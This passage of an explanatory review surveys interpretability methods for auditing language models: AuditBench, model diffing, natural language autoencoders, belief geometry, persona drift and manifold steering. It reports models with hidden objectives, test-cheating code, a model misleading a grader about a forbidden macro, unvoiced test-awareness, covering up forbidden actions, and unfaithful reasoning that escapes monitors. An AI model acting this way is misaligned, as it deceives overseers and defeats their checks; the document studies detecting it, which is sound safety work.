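In each case, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts and collected the results. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques worked no better than chat.

Tools that used the model's internals helped only on the easier targets. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder secrecy training, the five internal tools averaged 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 for chat alone. On models with the stronger secrecy training, they did 3 to 4 points worse than chat. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. On the hardest models, which had learned from transcripts and received the stronger secrecy training, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

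SAEs did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat and in 8 with SAEs. The SAEs helped because the agent could use active features about AI governance to decide what to ask. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with two of the prompting tools.

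Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often guessed wrong even when it had useful evidence, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE tool surfaced features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which pointed almost directly at the behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. In other runs the agent hardly used its tool, or followed a false lead. Steering the models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have, and cut the agent's success rate to 22.3 per cent.

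This gap matters for any new description of a model's internals, including a geometric one. Even if a list of manifolds contained the decisive entry, it wouldn't help an agent that couldn't turn that entry into a question. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Every AuditBench model started out as the same public model, so an auditor can ask what changed. This is called model diffing. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies it to the weights. If further training changes a matrix of weights by ΔW, singular value decomposition (SVD) writes that change as a sum of simple parts:

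ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction in the layer's input, vᵢ, and adds one direction to its output, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The method of *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) keeps only the strongest part (i = 1). The aim is to capture the implanted behaviour and little else. This did substantially better than earlier methods on models that had learned from documents, but hardly better than the baseline on models that had learned from transcripts.

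The study calls the changes from training "geometrically concentrated" only in the sense that one direction in each matrix accounts for much of the change in behaviour. The method doesn't look for a curve or assign positions on one. Some concentration is expected, because AuditBench implanted each behaviour with a training method that limited the change to 64 directions per matrix. A second method in the same study did just as well by comparing the two models' next-token predictions, without using weights or activations.

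Another detector based on the SVD of weight changes did poorly on a related task, which was to tell whether somebody had trained a model on harmful data. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) compares ways to do this and reports that the SVD detector scored between 0.57 and 0.66. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a harmful case above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

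Researchers can also compare two models' activations or single neurons. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes an earlier method that averages the difference between two models' activations on ordinary text and steers with the result to bring out what the newer model has learned. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours.

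Most of these methods need an earlier version of the model that doesn't have the objective. Benchmark designers can easily provide one. The developer of a real model also has earlier versions, but comparing one with the current model shows the effects of everything the model learned in between, most of it harmless. If an objective emerged gradually during that training, it might not stand out from the other changes.

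### Explanations in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) offers the auditor sentences in place of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation h and writes a short text z about it. The second reads only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

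where ĥ(z) is the rebuilt activation. The first copy earns a reward for texts from which the second can reconstruct well.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true. To get readable text, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalise the first copy for drifting too far from that style. The finished NLAs recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in activations. Their explanations often contain false details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text the model was reading. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

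Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the model from the auditing game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. They trained both the NLA and a comparison SAE on general text without the invented documents. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden objective in 12 to 15 per cent of runs. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3 per cent of runs, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's explanations along the answer, and found the behaviour described as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting them.

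The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study. Auditors of a real model could also start from a copy. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models. Giving auditors an NLA also raised their success rate when they could search all of the training data. When they could search only the pretraining texts, which included the invented documents, a simple search worked well and the NLA did not help.

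A success rate of 12 per cent can still be useful because an auditor can try again. If runs were independent, an auditor who did ten would find the objective at least once about 72 per cent of the time. But the auditor would also have several wrong reports and would need a way to pick out the right one.

Anthropic has used NLAs to audit models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. In a transcript from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro after being told not to, and added a variable stating that it had used none. The NLA explanation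 described this as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had not written anything about misleading one.

NLAs also suggest that models often suspect a test without mentioning it. In tests of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, the explanations showed this suspicion 16 per cent of the time, though the model never voiced it. In ordinary use, the figure was below 1 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure by making test prompts more realistic, which tended to lower it. They also steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested, and the measure moved in the expected direction.

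Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a good reconstruction shows only that an explanation contains enough information to identify the activation. The explanation can still be wrong about what the activation does. Suppose an activation occurs only while a model reads Korean court records, and its role is to predict the next date. The words "Korean court records" might be enough to reconstruct it, but they don't describe that role. The developers' measurements give the objection some support. When they deleted false claims from explanations, this harmed the reconstruction more if the claims were related to the input text than if they were unrelated, which suggests that a false claim can help reconstruction by being close to the subject.

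Šekrst and Geld apply the same reasoning to a model's suspicion that it is being tested. The checks show that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. That state could be a belief that this is a test, but it could also represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark, and the checks would give the same results in all three cases.

The objection is weaker against the auditing-game result, because there the researchers knew the true objective and could compare the auditors' reports with it. In a real audit nobody knows the true objective, so an explanation is only a lead. The Russian case is still well supported, because the faulty training examples exist whether or not the NLA described the model's state correctly. When an NLA finds nothing, there is no such evidence to check. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might treat the absence of a troubling explanation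 as proof that a model is safe. Neither the reconstruction score nor a 12 per cent success rate would justify that conclusion.

### What a manifold method would have to add

None of these audits used a manifold method. The 12 tools in AuditBench include SAEs, two kinds of steering and activation oracles, but none for finding curves or surfaces. NLAs currently give no insight into the geometry of representations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Team 2 came closest to a geometric step in the auditing game. They found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject to act on one of its biases, then examined features with similar directions, one of which led them to revealing training transcripts. This technique is useful, but it compares straight directions rather than curves or surfaces.

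The main difficulty is that an auditor doesn't know what to vary in the prompts. To study reward-model sycophancy, a researcher might tell the model that reward models like a certain style slightly, quite a lot or very much, and check whether its activations lie along a curve. But an auditor who could write those prompts would already have guessed the objective. The experiment could help confirm the guess and perhaps show how strongly the objective responds to new information.

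An objective may also vary too little to trace out a shape. One of the reward-model features was active on 96 per cent of the markers that open the assistant's turn. If a model pursues an objective in nearly every conversation, the objective's contribution to the activation at that marker could be almost constant, which would make it a single point on any manifold. An SAE feature can still represent a constant contribution if the SAE's training data include other text where that contribution is absent.

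Methods that search without labels don't require auditors to guess what to look for, and one of them found the manifold of scientific uncertainty in Llama. They may be less able to find loyalty to a hidden goal, which, unlike scientific uncertainty, may not come in degrees or appear often in ordinary text.

Geometry might be more useful for connecting scattered evidence. The SAE in the NLA experiment had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the underlying motive. A method that grouped the chocolate feature with features for odd variable names and for avoiding doctors would have helped an auditor a lot. Grouping features that are active together probably wouldn't do this, because recipes, code and medical questions seldom occur in the same text. The main exceptions would be documents that list the biases, and an auditor who had those wouldn't need the grouping.

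Alternatively, the model may add the same "graders like this" component to its activations in all these cases. An auditor could look for what the activations have in common when the model behaves oddly. If the common part were a single direction, an ordinary feature or probe could represent it. A manifold method would have an advantage only if the motive's representation were curved, for example if it changed gradually with the kind of task. Researchers have not shown this for any hidden objective.

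### Judging methods by test tasks

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, would settle such questions by experiment. Their interpretability team at Google DeepMind has moved away from the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks and now tries to solve safety problems directly, using empirical feedback to measure progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends working on proxy tasks, which are problems researchers can test on today's models as stand-ins for the ones they ultimately care about.

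One example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They needed only this one direction to show that the original result was misleading, and did not have to catalogue the model's concepts or describe their geometry.

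By this standard, manifold methods have no successes in auditing yet, and SAEs have a mixed record. The test tasks may favour other tools, however. The auditing-game model learned its objective from documents that state it outright, which suits any method that can find or recover those documents. AuditBench used narrow training to implant its behaviours, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to audit than ones whose problems emerge more diffusely. If a model acquired a motive gradually, from many small rewards, there might be no document that states it and no single feature that represents it.

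That is a good reason to build harder test tasks, but manifold methods still need to be tested. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, agent and evaluation code, so researchers could already run a first comparison. They would give the agent groups of features, or blocks that each cover a whole manifold, and see whether it beat the 35.5 per cent it achieved with chat alone. To show that the geometry helped, they would also have to compare this agent with one that received the same features ungrouped.

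Manifold methods might work better when investigators already know what the model did. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into finding the causes of incidents in which AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators have the transcript and know when the model acted. They can vary the circumstances gradually, for example by making a prohibition more or less explicit, and record how the activations change. This would give a manifold method the known variable that it lacks when the auditor starts with no suspicion.

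## Tracking how a model's state changes as it reads and writes

An investigator with the transcript of an incident can record an activation for every token. These activations form a path, and a dynamics account describes where the path is heading, how fast it moves and when it switches from one region to another.

A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, computes each token's activation from that token and everything before it, rather than carrying a single state forward and adjusting it. Consecutive activations depend on nearly the same text, so they may well be similar, but they don't have to keep changing in the same direction, and whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

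### Text as evidence

One account of these paths treats the state as a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for hypotheses such as who is speaking or what the speaker wants. Each new piece of text shifts those probabilities. With two hypotheses, a convenient measure is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The log-odds are zero when the hypotheses are equally likely, and the effects of independent pieces of evidence on the log-odds add up.

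*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of changing a model's behaviour as changes in its beliefs. Examples in the prompt act as evidence, while steering changes the belief the model starts with. If a model starts with log-odds of −4 on answering as a psychopath would, and each example of such an answer adds 0.5, it reaches even odds after eight examples. Steering that adds 2 to the starting log-odds reduces the number of examples needed to four.

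| Examples | Log-odds | Probability | Log-odds, steered | Probability, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% | +2 | 88% |
| 12 | +2 | 88% | +4 | 98% |

The log-odds rise steadily, but the behaviour seems to switch. Without steering, the first four examples raise the probability by 10 percentage points and the next four by 38.

The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fit to real models is

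log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

where b is the starting point, m the steering strength, a the effect of one unit of steering, N the number of examples and γ their weight. The table assumes that α is zero. In real models α is positive, so later examples add less than earlier ones, and this changes what steering does. If α were 0.5, and γ were set so that the unsteered model still needed eight examples, the same steering shift would cut the number to two, because covering half the distance would take only a quarter of the examples.

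The researchers tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, using up to 128 examples in which the model says whether it would make a given statement. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a 0.98 correlation with the model's behaviour. It also predicted well how many examples it would take to reach even odds. The formula fitted Llama-3.1-70B equally well, but that model adopted the personas after only a few examples. These results are directly relevant to many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour.

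The formula fails under strong steering, when the answers fall to chance however many examples the prompt contains. It also fits averages over many questions better than single answers. Bigelow and colleagues steer activations along a single direction, but they infer the model's belief from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in its output. All the persona examples supported the persona, so the experiments don't show how quickly a model would drop it after seeing evidence against it.

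### A belief that has to change

*The Shape of Beliefs*, by Sarfati and colleagues at Goodfire, tracks the activations themselves and includes a reversal. Llama-3.2-1B reads a long list of numbers drawn from a bell curve and predicts the next one. Its activations for different averages lie along one curve, and those for different standard deviations lie along another, roughly at right angles to the first. In the main test, the first thousand numbers have an average of 300 and the rest have an average of 700, with a standard deviation of 100 throughout.

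The model's predicted average soon settles at 700. It evidently gives the old numbers less weight, since the average of the whole list would still be only 392 after 300 new ones. The predicted spread widens at the switch and takes about 300 tokens to return to its true value, so the model passes through a stage of uncertainty. If the path had followed the curve of averages, the model would have passed through a stage of confidently predicting numbers around 500.

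A monitor that measured only progress from 300 to 700 would miss that uncertainty. A monitor of how a model represents its user could have the same problem. A state split between "student" and "attacker" might score the same on a single scale as a state that consistently represents the user as "slightly suspicious", although the model could respond very differently to the next message in each case.

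An independent reproduction with the same model found the same curves and the same difference in speed between the average and the spread. It couldn't match some published figures for interpolating between probes, even with the original code, but the result about the path doesn't depend on them. The larger limitation is that the work covers only numbers. Sarfati and colleagues leave open whether it extends to ordinary language, partly because a continuous scale is harder to find there.

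### Belief states in a triangle

For some sources of text, researchers can calculate in advance the path a model's state should take. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used hidden Markov models to generate such text. These models move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. One example emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats.

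A reader who joins this sequence at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of one third. Suppose the first symbol is 0. It could be the fixed 0 or a random bit that happened to be 0, and the fixed 0 is twice as likely. If the next symbol is 1, the random bit is ruled out, because a fixed 0 always follows it. The reader now knows that the next symbol will be random and the one after it will be 0. In general, if η is the row of probabilities for the hidden states, then after symbol x it becomes

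η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state.

When a process has three hidden states, a belief about its current state is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and each symbol moves the point. For one such process, the reachable points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on symbols from this process, then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, including activations not used in the fitting. When they shuffled the beliefs among the activations before fitting, the mapped points collapsed to a single point.

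The networks also kept distinctions that they didn't need for predicting the next symbol. In the example above, a reader gives even odds on the next symbol both at the start and after "01", but knows the symbol after that only in the second case. In a process where different beliefs often give the same next-symbol prediction, differences between beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while differences between next-symbol predictions accounted for only 31 per cent. Shai and colleagues recovered this geometry by combining all the layers. The final layer alone did not contain it, so a monitor that reads one layer could miss part of a belief.

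Those networks had been trained only on the process in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) found similar geometry in six ordinary open-weight language models. They gave each model 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. At the best layer, linear probes explained 83 to 99 per cent of the variation in the correct beliefs. Replacing the part of the activation that the probes read with an unrelated belief made the predictions much worse, while inserting the correct belief did little harm, so the models use that part to make predictions.

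Balcells and colleagues found that the models' activations often contained better predictions than the models finally gave. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that looks only at the last three to five letters. The path of a model's activations can therefore look closer to ideal reasoning than the resulting behaviour.

The models also needed 5,000 to 10,000 letters before they predicted well. Fitting the probes required knowing the correct belief at every step, but nobody knows the hidden states behind a real conversation. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that the hidden process in the original experiments determined the whole toy language, so success there doesn't show that models do the same with English. It also distinguishes the geometry of beliefs from that of concepts. The weekday ring arranges the days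 themselves, whereas a belief about the current day assigns a probability to each of them, and the two shapes needn't be related.

Another gap is that the theory specifies what an ideal predictor must track but not how a network will generalise to sequences missing from its training, as *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes. Those sequences may be the ones that matter most for safety.

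### Drift away from the assistant persona

Researchers who study real behaviour in conversations have used simpler geometry. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are single directions for traits such as sycophancy, and used them to detect changes in character caused by further training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that shows how far a model is from its usual character as a helpful assistant.

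Researchers had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations over the answers. A model's assistant axis is its average activation for ordinary answers minus its average for the roles. The researchers then ran conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users and measured each reply's position on the axis. The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

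Lu and colleagues conclude that the position of a model's reply depends mostly on the user's latest message. The content of that message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. This suggests that "drift" is not a slow movement with momentum. Long conversations can still drift because the user's messages change along with the model's replies, but then much of the drift is in the conversation and not in the model alone.

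To test whether position predicts harm, a model was given a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The position of the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful second replies at between 0.39 and 0.52, which means it accounted for about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The first reply came before the request, so its position can be used to forecast harm. But a warning system based on distance from the assistant would produce many false alarms, because a model playing an angel is about as far away as one playing a demon and much less likely to help with the request.

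In one conversation, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B. The model's position on the axis fell gradually, and it eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. A monitor could have flagged the decline before that reply, though Lu and colleagues chose the case as an illustration. Their intervention is stronger evidence that the axis matters. When they stopped activations from falling below a typical value on the axis, harmful replies to jailbreaks that assign a persona fell by nearly 60 per cent, and the model did no worse on tests of ability.

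Some researchers describe the assistant persona as an attractor, a region the model's state returns to after a disturbance. In another of Lu and colleagues' conversations, a jailbreak made Qwen 3 32B play a broker of insider information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its state returned to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. This is consistent with an attractor, but also with the simpler finding that requests for explanations put a model near the assistant end wherever it was before. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses conversations with no human partner and cites earlier work in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself.

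### One reading for each turn

The assistant axis measures only one thing. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average the activations over all the tokens in a turn and train an SAE on the averages. They aim to describe a long conversation more broadly without needing thousands of readings per turn. Anthropic, where two of them work, credits the idea to earlier research on persona vectors, in which averaged activations had worked well.

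Averaging a model's activations over a turn removes much of what changes from token to token, such as grammar, and keeps what lasts through the turn, such as topic or tone. In one chat from a public collection, the assistant wrongly stated that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The researchers recorded the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as it read this reply. Ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) features corresponded to digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had active features for wrong answers to number puzzles.

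An AI judge compared turn-averaged features with ordinary features ranked by peak strength, and preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn in 79.7 per cent of comparisons. The ordinary features were better for picking out the right turn from ten candidates, succeeding 95.0 per cent of the time against 73.9 per cent, because they preserve distinctive words. The preference for turn-averaged features depends on the judge. When the researchers supplied the start of the judge's answer, one model's preference fell to about 50 per cent, and they treated that setting as unreliable.

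Der and colleagues also traced a 14-turn conversation in which a model first refused, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. Working backwards from the nonsense, they found a strong contribution from a feature for jailbreak attempts, which led back to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. With ordinary features, the same search led to chemical names and the JSON data format. The first search gives a plausible account of how the conversation went wrong, but it covers only one conversation, analysed by hand after the fact.

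The method tracks many straight directions at once, but no curves, and averages over the tokens in each turn to produce one point. If a model uses ten tokens of a 200-token reply to plan how to mislead the user, those tokens make up 5 per cent of the average. Compared with ordinary features, the method would make slow changes over a conversation easier to see and brief changes harder to see.

### Whether the path gives better warning

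The worked example is the clearest case for an early warning. After four examples the model still behaves normally 88 per cent of the time, but its log-odds have covered half the distance to the switch, so extrapolating the line could predict the switch four examples in advance. This works because every example pushes the log-odds in the same direction. Extrapolating from previous turns is much less promising in conversation, where the latest message largely determines the state's position but is little help in predicting how it changes.

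Tracking a model's state across a text might make warnings more reliable. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, tested this on seven reasoning models. They trained probes to predict from the prompt and the written reasoning whether the final answer would be harmful. A probe that read only the last token scored 72.0 on average, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Taking the strongest signals from the whole text raised the average to 92.5. Single-token readings were erratic, changing by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1.

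Most of that gain comes from looking at many positions, regardless of their order. To test whether the shape of the path adds anything, the researchers gave a second classifier measures such as the slope of the probe's score, its variability and how long it stayed high. They trained the probes on one set of safety prompts, WildGuardMix, and tested them on another, Aegis.

| Model | Strongest signals only | With path measures | With path measures, fitted on Aegis |
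|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 73.4 | 81.6 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5 | 86.3 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.9 | 80.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.6 | 81.0 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.0 | 78.6 | 90.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 30.7 | 80.2 | 93.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46.2 | 83.5 | 90.7 |

For the two Gemma models, the probe failed completely on the new prompts, and adding the path measures corrected the failure. For the other five models, the path measures added about 5 points on average when the classifier was trained without Aegis data. The right-hand column is higher partly because that classifier was trained on examples from the same source as the test. Across all their tests, Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that path measures helped most where the probe was weakest and added little where it was already strong.

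The hardest cases to catch have written reasoning that looks safe but a harmful answer, so a person reading the reasoning would miss them. The path measures gave no significant advantage in these unfaithful cases. With the threshold set to allow 5 per cent false alarms, both methods caught roughly 40 per cent of them. If one response in a hundred were unfaithful in this way, a monitor checking 10,000 responses would catch about 40 of the 100 and raise about 495 false alarms, or about twelve for every real case it caught.

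## Steering behaviour along a manifold

A monitor can flag harmful answers, but developers usually want to reduce the unwanted tendencies they find in a model. Most steering methods try to do this by pushing activations in a straight line, which can take them off the manifold if the concept lies on a curve.

### Two paths between the same points

Suppose h₀ is a model's average activation when the correct answer is Monday, and h₁ its average when the answer is Thursday. Linear steering follows the straight line between them as t goes from 0 to 1:

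π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁

Adding t times the steering vector h₁ − h₀ to h₀ gives the same path. Manifold steering needs a function s that turns an intrinsic coordinate, such as an angle, into the corresponding point on the manifold. It finds the coordinates u₀ and u₁ of the two activations, moves between those coordinates, and maps the result back into activation space:

π(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁)

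If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, with Monday at 0 degrees, then Thursday is at 154 degrees. Halfway along the manifold path from Monday to Thursday, the activation is at 77 degrees, between Tuesday and Wednesday and still on the circle. Halfway along the straight path, the activation points in the same direction, but its length is only 0.22 (cos 77°). It is then 0.81 from the nearest day, almost as far as one day is from the next (0.87).

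| t | Straight path: angle | Straight path: length | Manifold path: angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0° (Monday) |
| 1/3 | 22° | 0.39 | 51° (Tuesday) |
| 1/2 | 77° | 0.22 | 77° |
| 2/3 | 133° | 0.39 | 103° (Wednesday) |
| 1 | 154° | 1.00 | 154° (Thursday) |

The angle also changes unevenly along the straight path. A third of the way along, it is still closer to Monday than to Tuesday. It then passes quickly through Tuesday and Wednesday, while the vector is near its shortest. If the model reads the day from the angle, its answer will seem to jump from Monday to Thursday.

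For this circle, a simple fix is to stretch every point on the straight path back to length one. Spherical steering methods do something similar by rotating activations instead of adding to them. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that seven language models represent concepts mainly by angle, which supports rotation, but that length still matters for the stability and later effects of steering. Stretching works only because this circle is centred on the origin, and it would not fix a path across a curve that folds back on itself.

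The two paths start and end at the same points, so the choice between them matters mostly for the intermediate states. A developer who wants to switch a model from one known state to another may gain little from the curve, but one who wants to reduce a trait only somewhat needs the model to behave sensibly in those intermediate states.

### Matching curves in activations and answers

The main experiments come from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28, near the end of the network, and kept the 64 dimensions in which the activations varied most. They then averaged the activations for questions with the same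 correct answer and drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the averages. The curve was closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages.

They then fitted a second curve to the model's answers. For each weekday question, the model gives a probability to each of the seven days, with an eighth entry for all other tokens. The team measured the distance between two such lists, p and q, as

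d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

where √p is the list of square roots. The distance is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. The answers also form a ring, because a model that answers "Monday" gives most of the remaining probability to Sunday and Tuesday. Wurgaft and colleagues call this second curve the behaviour manifold.

If the two curves match, answers that are far apart along one should be far apart along the other. For weekdays, the correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.99. Straight-line distances between activations matched distances along the behaviour manifold less well, especially for ages.

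The team tested whether the curve affects behaviour by steering between pairs of answers in 50 steps, both along the manifold and in a straight line. On the manifold path, probability moved from each day to the next in order. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single day.

The score for each of the 50 steps is the step's distance from the nearest point q on the behaviour manifold, −ln Σ√(pᵢqᵢ). A low sum of these scores means that the steered answers resemble ones the model gives without steering.

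| Task | Distance correlation: curve | Distance correlation: straight | Departure from natural output: manifold | Departure from natural output: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

By this measure, manifold steering was 2.8 times better on average. But the linear total for weekdays is small, averaging about 0.019 per step over 50 steps, which is an overlap of 98 per cent with a natural answer. Most of the straight path must therefore be harmless, and the deviation is presumably concentrated near the middle of the longer paths. For ages, the average overlap on the straight path is only about 76 per cent.

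### From answers back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the behaviour manifold and searched for activations that would make the model give the answers on that path. The search started from a straight line and had no information about the activation curve, but its result bent towards that curve. On a scale where 1 means lying exactly on the curve, the weekday result scored 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. Results were similar for months and letters, and weaker for ages (0.47 against 0.24). For every task except weekdays, the search also lightly penalised activations of unusual length, which may have helped it stay near the curve.

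This is good evidence that the curve reflects real structure in the model, at least near the output. With only a few layers left to run, an activation has to carry most of what determines the answer, so we should expect some resemblance between the two geometries. Still, Goodfire, where much of the team works, is right in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* that the two didn't have to align. A match in an early layer, where the model is still computing the answer, would be more surprising and more useful for safety. Wurgaft and colleagues leave controlling the intermediate quantities in that computation to future work.

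They extended the method to surfaces using the grids of unrelated words that Park and colleagues had taught models through the prompt alone. On a five-by-five grid, they fitted a curved sheet to the activations and steered along one coordinate at a time. Steering horizontally moved the model's position from left to right and barely changed its vertical position. Linear steering again jumped between the endpoints. A nine-by-nine cylinder gave similar results.

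The mountain-car model, whose garbled images the first section described, shows how badly steering along straight lines can fail. The wall and the goal are at opposite ends of the valley, but the model's activations for the car at those two positions are close together. Straight-line distances between activations had a correlation of only 0.06 with distances along the behaviour manifold, compared with 0.99 for distances along the activation curve. Some of that 0.99 agreement follows from how the team defined the model's "behaviour" here, which was by measuring how close an activation was to points on the fitted activation curve. The predicted images are better evidence because the model's own decoder produced them.

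### How much credit the curve deserves

In the language-model comparison, the two methods differed in how much of the activation they replaced, as well as in the shape of the path. Manifold steering replaced only the 64 chosen dimensions and left the rest unchanged, while linear steering replaced the whole activation. Some of linear steering's unnatural output could therefore come from discarding information about the prompt rather than from the shape of its path.

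*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) confined both methods to the same 64 dimensions, using the instruction-tuned version of the model. On weekdays the difference almost vanished, with scores of 0.1014 for the straight line and 0.1011 for the spline. (These scores aren't on the same scale as the earlier ones.) But neither method steered well, since the target day had a probability of only 4.9 per cent at the end of the path, so the result is weak evidence about which path is better when steering works. A fair test would run both methods in the same 64 dimensions on the original model. In the mountain-car model, both methods replaced the whole activation and the straight path still failed, so geometry probably explains part of the language-model result as well.

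Oozeer and colleagues mainly wanted to remove the need for labels. The spline method requires someone to sort the activations by correct answer and decide whether the curve is open or closed. Their method needs only a list of relevant output tokens, such as the names of the seven days. They train a network φ so that the distance between φ(h) and φ(h′) matches the distance between the answers that the activations h and h′ produce. They then look for the shortest path between two activations, using φ to measure length. The length of each step depends on how much it changes the answer, so the shortest path can bend in activation space.

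| Task | Departure from natural output: better of line and spline | Departure: learned path | Final probability of target: line or spline | Final probability: learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.009 | 5% | 20% |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.046 | 13% | 47% |
| Letters | 0.023 | 0.035 | 6% | 7% |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.531 | 14% | 79% |

The learned path always gave the target more probability. It was more natural for weekdays and months, but less natural for letters and ages. This comparison has a similar flaw to the earlier one, because the learned method replaced the whole activation while the others changed only 64 dimensions. When Oozeer and colleagues confined the learned method to those dimensions, it steered no better than a straight line. They acknowledge the mismatch, and also that their weekday data contain only 49 distinct questions, each phrased in many ways.

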